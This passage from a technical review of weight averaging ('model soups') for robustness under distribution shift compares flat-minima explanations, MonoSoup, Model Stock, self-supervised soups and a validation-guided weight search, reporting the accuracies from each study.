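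When Ramé and colleagues used test-domain data to select models, IRM scored 58.5% in this domain and ERM 21.5%, while the average of 20 runs stayed at 10.6%. This comparison puts averaging at a disadvantage, because a uniform average includes every run and so cannot benefit from model selection.

### The rival explanation: flat minima

*SWAD* attributes its success to flat minima. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the parameters change slightly, and sharp if it rises quickly. The loss surface for test data differs somewhat from the one for training data, so a network at a sharp minimum may have a high loss at test time, while one in the middle of a wide, flat region still has a low loss. *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026) gives the same intuition for SWA.

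Ramé and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that the theorem behind *SWAD* gives no reason to expect averaging to help more under a large shift than under no shift. The theorem bounds the test loss by a sum that includes a measure of flatness and the distance between the training and test distributions, and flatness does not affect that distance.

The second objection comes from experiments with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that searches for flat minima directly. On one OfficeHome domain, SAM found minima about as flat as those from weight averaging but was less accurate. On the five DomainBed datasets, the published mean accuracies were 63.3% for ERM, 64.5% for SAM, 66.9% for SWAD, and 65.5% for SWAD and SAM together. If flatness were the whole explanation, adding SAM should have improved SWAD, but it lowered the mean by 1.4 points. Ramé and colleagues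 found that checkpoints from a SAM run make more similar errors, which would leave less variance for averaging to remove.

These results are good evidence that flatness is not the main cause, but it may still contribute, since SAM beat ERM by 1.2 points. Flatness also helps determine whether networks are suitable for averaging. *Model soups* (Wortsman et al.) approximates the difference in loss between a soup and an ensemble in terms of how sharply the loss curves along the line between the networks and how confident their predictions are.

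### Rare groups

The ImageNet and DomainBed comparisons above use average accuracy, which can hide failures on rare groups. Colored MNIST comes closer to a worst-group test. A score near 10% in the reversed domain means the networks misclassified almost every image whose colour pointed to the wrong label, and averaging their weights did not change this.

The decomposition suggests that the benefit of averaging on a dataset such as CelebA would depend on why the networks do badly on the rare group. If they all treat short hair as a sign that a person is not blond, the error is mostly bias. If they were trained on too few blond men to recognise them reliably, more of the error is variance, which averaging can reduce. Ko and colleagues' ensemble of 20 networks still misclassified most blond men, so most of the error was shared. A weight average that behaves like an ensemble should have a similar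 limit. Averaging may help more with classes that are merely rare, and Fuller and colleagues list class imbalance among the problems on which soups have helped.

A developer could also average the networks' weights and then refit the last layer on balanced data. Ramé and colleagues tested a related combination for domain shift. They trained on three of the four styles in OfficeHome and refitted the last layer on 20% of the images in the fourth. Accuracy on the fourth style was 70.4% with features from an average of 20 runs and 68.0% with features from ERM. Averaging might also improve results when the last layer is refitted on group-balanced data, but this experiment had no rare groups.

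### Getting the benefit from one fine-tuned network

A soup needs many fine-tuned networks, while public repositories often offer only one. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, propose MonoSoup, which edits a single fine-tuned network using only its weights and those of the pre-trained original. For each layer, it takes the matrix of changes that fine-tuning made and splits it by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. The strongest patterns form one part, W_high, and the rest form another, W_low. The layer's new change is

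λ_high W_high + λ_low W_low, with λ_high = 1 − λ_low

The weight on the weaker part is

λ_low = ρ + (1 − ρ)c

where ρ is the squared ratio of the first singular value in the weak part to the largest one overall, and c² is the weak part's share of the sum of squared singular values. Suppose that the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1, and that the first two form the strong part. Then ρ is (1/4)² = 0.06 and c is √(2/22) = 0.30, so λ_low is about 0.35 and λ_high about 0.65. Both are below 1, so MonoSoup pulls the whole layer back towards its pre-trained weights. If both were 0.5, the result would be exactly WiSE-FT with α = 0.5.

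The researchers applied MonoSoup to the 70 CLIP models from *Model soups*. The table gives mean accuracy on the five shifted test sets for four of those models. The uniform soup of all 70 models scored 51.4%.

| Starting model | Before | After MonoSoup | Difference from uniform soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ImageNet accuracy | 48.0% | 48.9% | −2.5 |
| Lowest ImageNet accuracy | 38.6% | 45.2% | −6.2 |
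| Highest accuracy under shift | 50.7% | 50.9% | −0.5 |
| Lowest accuracy under shift | 36.7% | 42.8% | −8.6 |

MonoSoup is good at improving poor models, but the claim that it matches or exceeds methods that use many models is too strong. A version with a hand-set threshold for dividing the two parts reached 51.6% when applied to the third model, slightly above the uniform soup. But finding that starting model requires labelled data from the shifted distribution, and the edited model's ImageNet accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 79.9% for the soup.

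The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, in three ways and tested it on mathematics and science questions. They report gains of up to 9.2 points, but this is over the model before fine-tuning. MonoSoup gained 0.7 to 1.9 points over the fine-tuned versions on the three benchmarks they treat as out-of-distribution. One of these, GSM8K-Platinum, is a corrected version of an ordinary test set, so it hardly measures a shift.

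Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also used Model Stock, an earlier method, to combine about 2,400 pairs of the CLIP models. Model Stock averages the changes that two fine-tuning runs made to each layer, then multiplies the average by 2c/(1 + c), where c is now the cosine of the angle between the two changes. This factor is 1 when the changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so the average shrinks more where the runs disagree. The researchers conclude that combining works best when the changes point in similar directions.

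*Model soups* had reported the opposite, with larger gains for pairs at wider angles. The conflict may arise because the two studies measured gains differently. Wortsman and colleagues compared the combined model with the pair's mean accuracy, while Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared it with the better of the two. Combining a good model with a poor one can therefore produce a gain by the first measure and a loss by the second. The decomposition also gives a reason to expect both effects, since networks that differ more have a lower covariance but a larger locality term.

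### Adding unlabelled images or a search

Fuller and colleagues make the networks in a soup more varied by adding a stage of self-supervised training, which learns from images without labels. In their main experiments, they train each copy of a pre-trained network this way, then fine-tune it on labelled ImageNet images before averaging the copies' weights. When all the training images came from ImageNet, the new soup scored 32.3% on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C and 22.9% on LAION-C, compared with 30.9% and 22.1% for a plain supervised soup. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was practically the same.

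The gains were larger when the self-supervised stage used unlabelled images with the test distortions. Accuracy rose to 35.7% on ImageNet-C and 29.5% on LAION-C, which is 4.8 and 7.4 points above the plain soup. This stage used different images from the tests but the same distortions, so the distortions were no longer unfamiliar at test time. A control soup whose members all came from one self-supervised run on the same distorted images scored 35.1% and 27.4%. Most of the improvement over the plain soup therefore came from training on the distortions, and varying the self-supervised runs added 0.6 and 2.1 points.

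Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, use labelled validation data to search for a better average. They start with two fine-tuned CLIP models and their average, then try moving each of the three towards or away from the pre-trained weights in steps of various sizes. They accept a move only if it raises validation accuracy. They then add the average of the three resulting models, repeat the search with smaller steps and keep the best model. The shifted test sets in the table are ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

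| Model | ImageNet | Shifted test sets | Gain over plain average under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 63.3% | 47.2% | +3.7 |
| Better fine-tuned model | 78.4% | 41.9% | −1.7 |
| Plain average of two | 79.0% | 43.6% | – |
| Model Stock | 79.7% | 48.9% | +5.3 |
| Search with ImageNet labels | 79.5% | 47.5% | +3.9 |
| Search with ImageNet-A labels | 76.4% | 51.8% | +8.3 |
| Search with ImageNet-R labels | 71.3% | 51.4% | +7.8 |
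| Search with ImageNet-Sketch labels | 77.2% | 51.9% | +8.3 |

With only ImageNet labels, the search did worse than Model Stock, which uses no validation data. With labels from a shifted dataset, it did better under shift but lost accuracy on ImageNet. It fell 2 to 3 points below the plain average there when the labels came from ImageNet-A or ImageNet-Sketch, and almost 8 points when they came from ImageNet-R. The search also improved accuracy on shifted datasets that hadn't supplied the labels. For example, with about 1,500 labelled images from ImageNet-A, it reached 71.5% on ImageNet-R, compared with 67.1% for Model Stock.

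The plain average is a weak baseline here because it contains none of the pre-trained weights. Buades and Lisani do not report interpolating it halfway back to the pre-trained model, as WiSE-FT would, so it is unclear how much the search improves on that. A developer with 1,500 labelled images from the new setting could also use them to refit the last layer, and should compare the result with that of the search.
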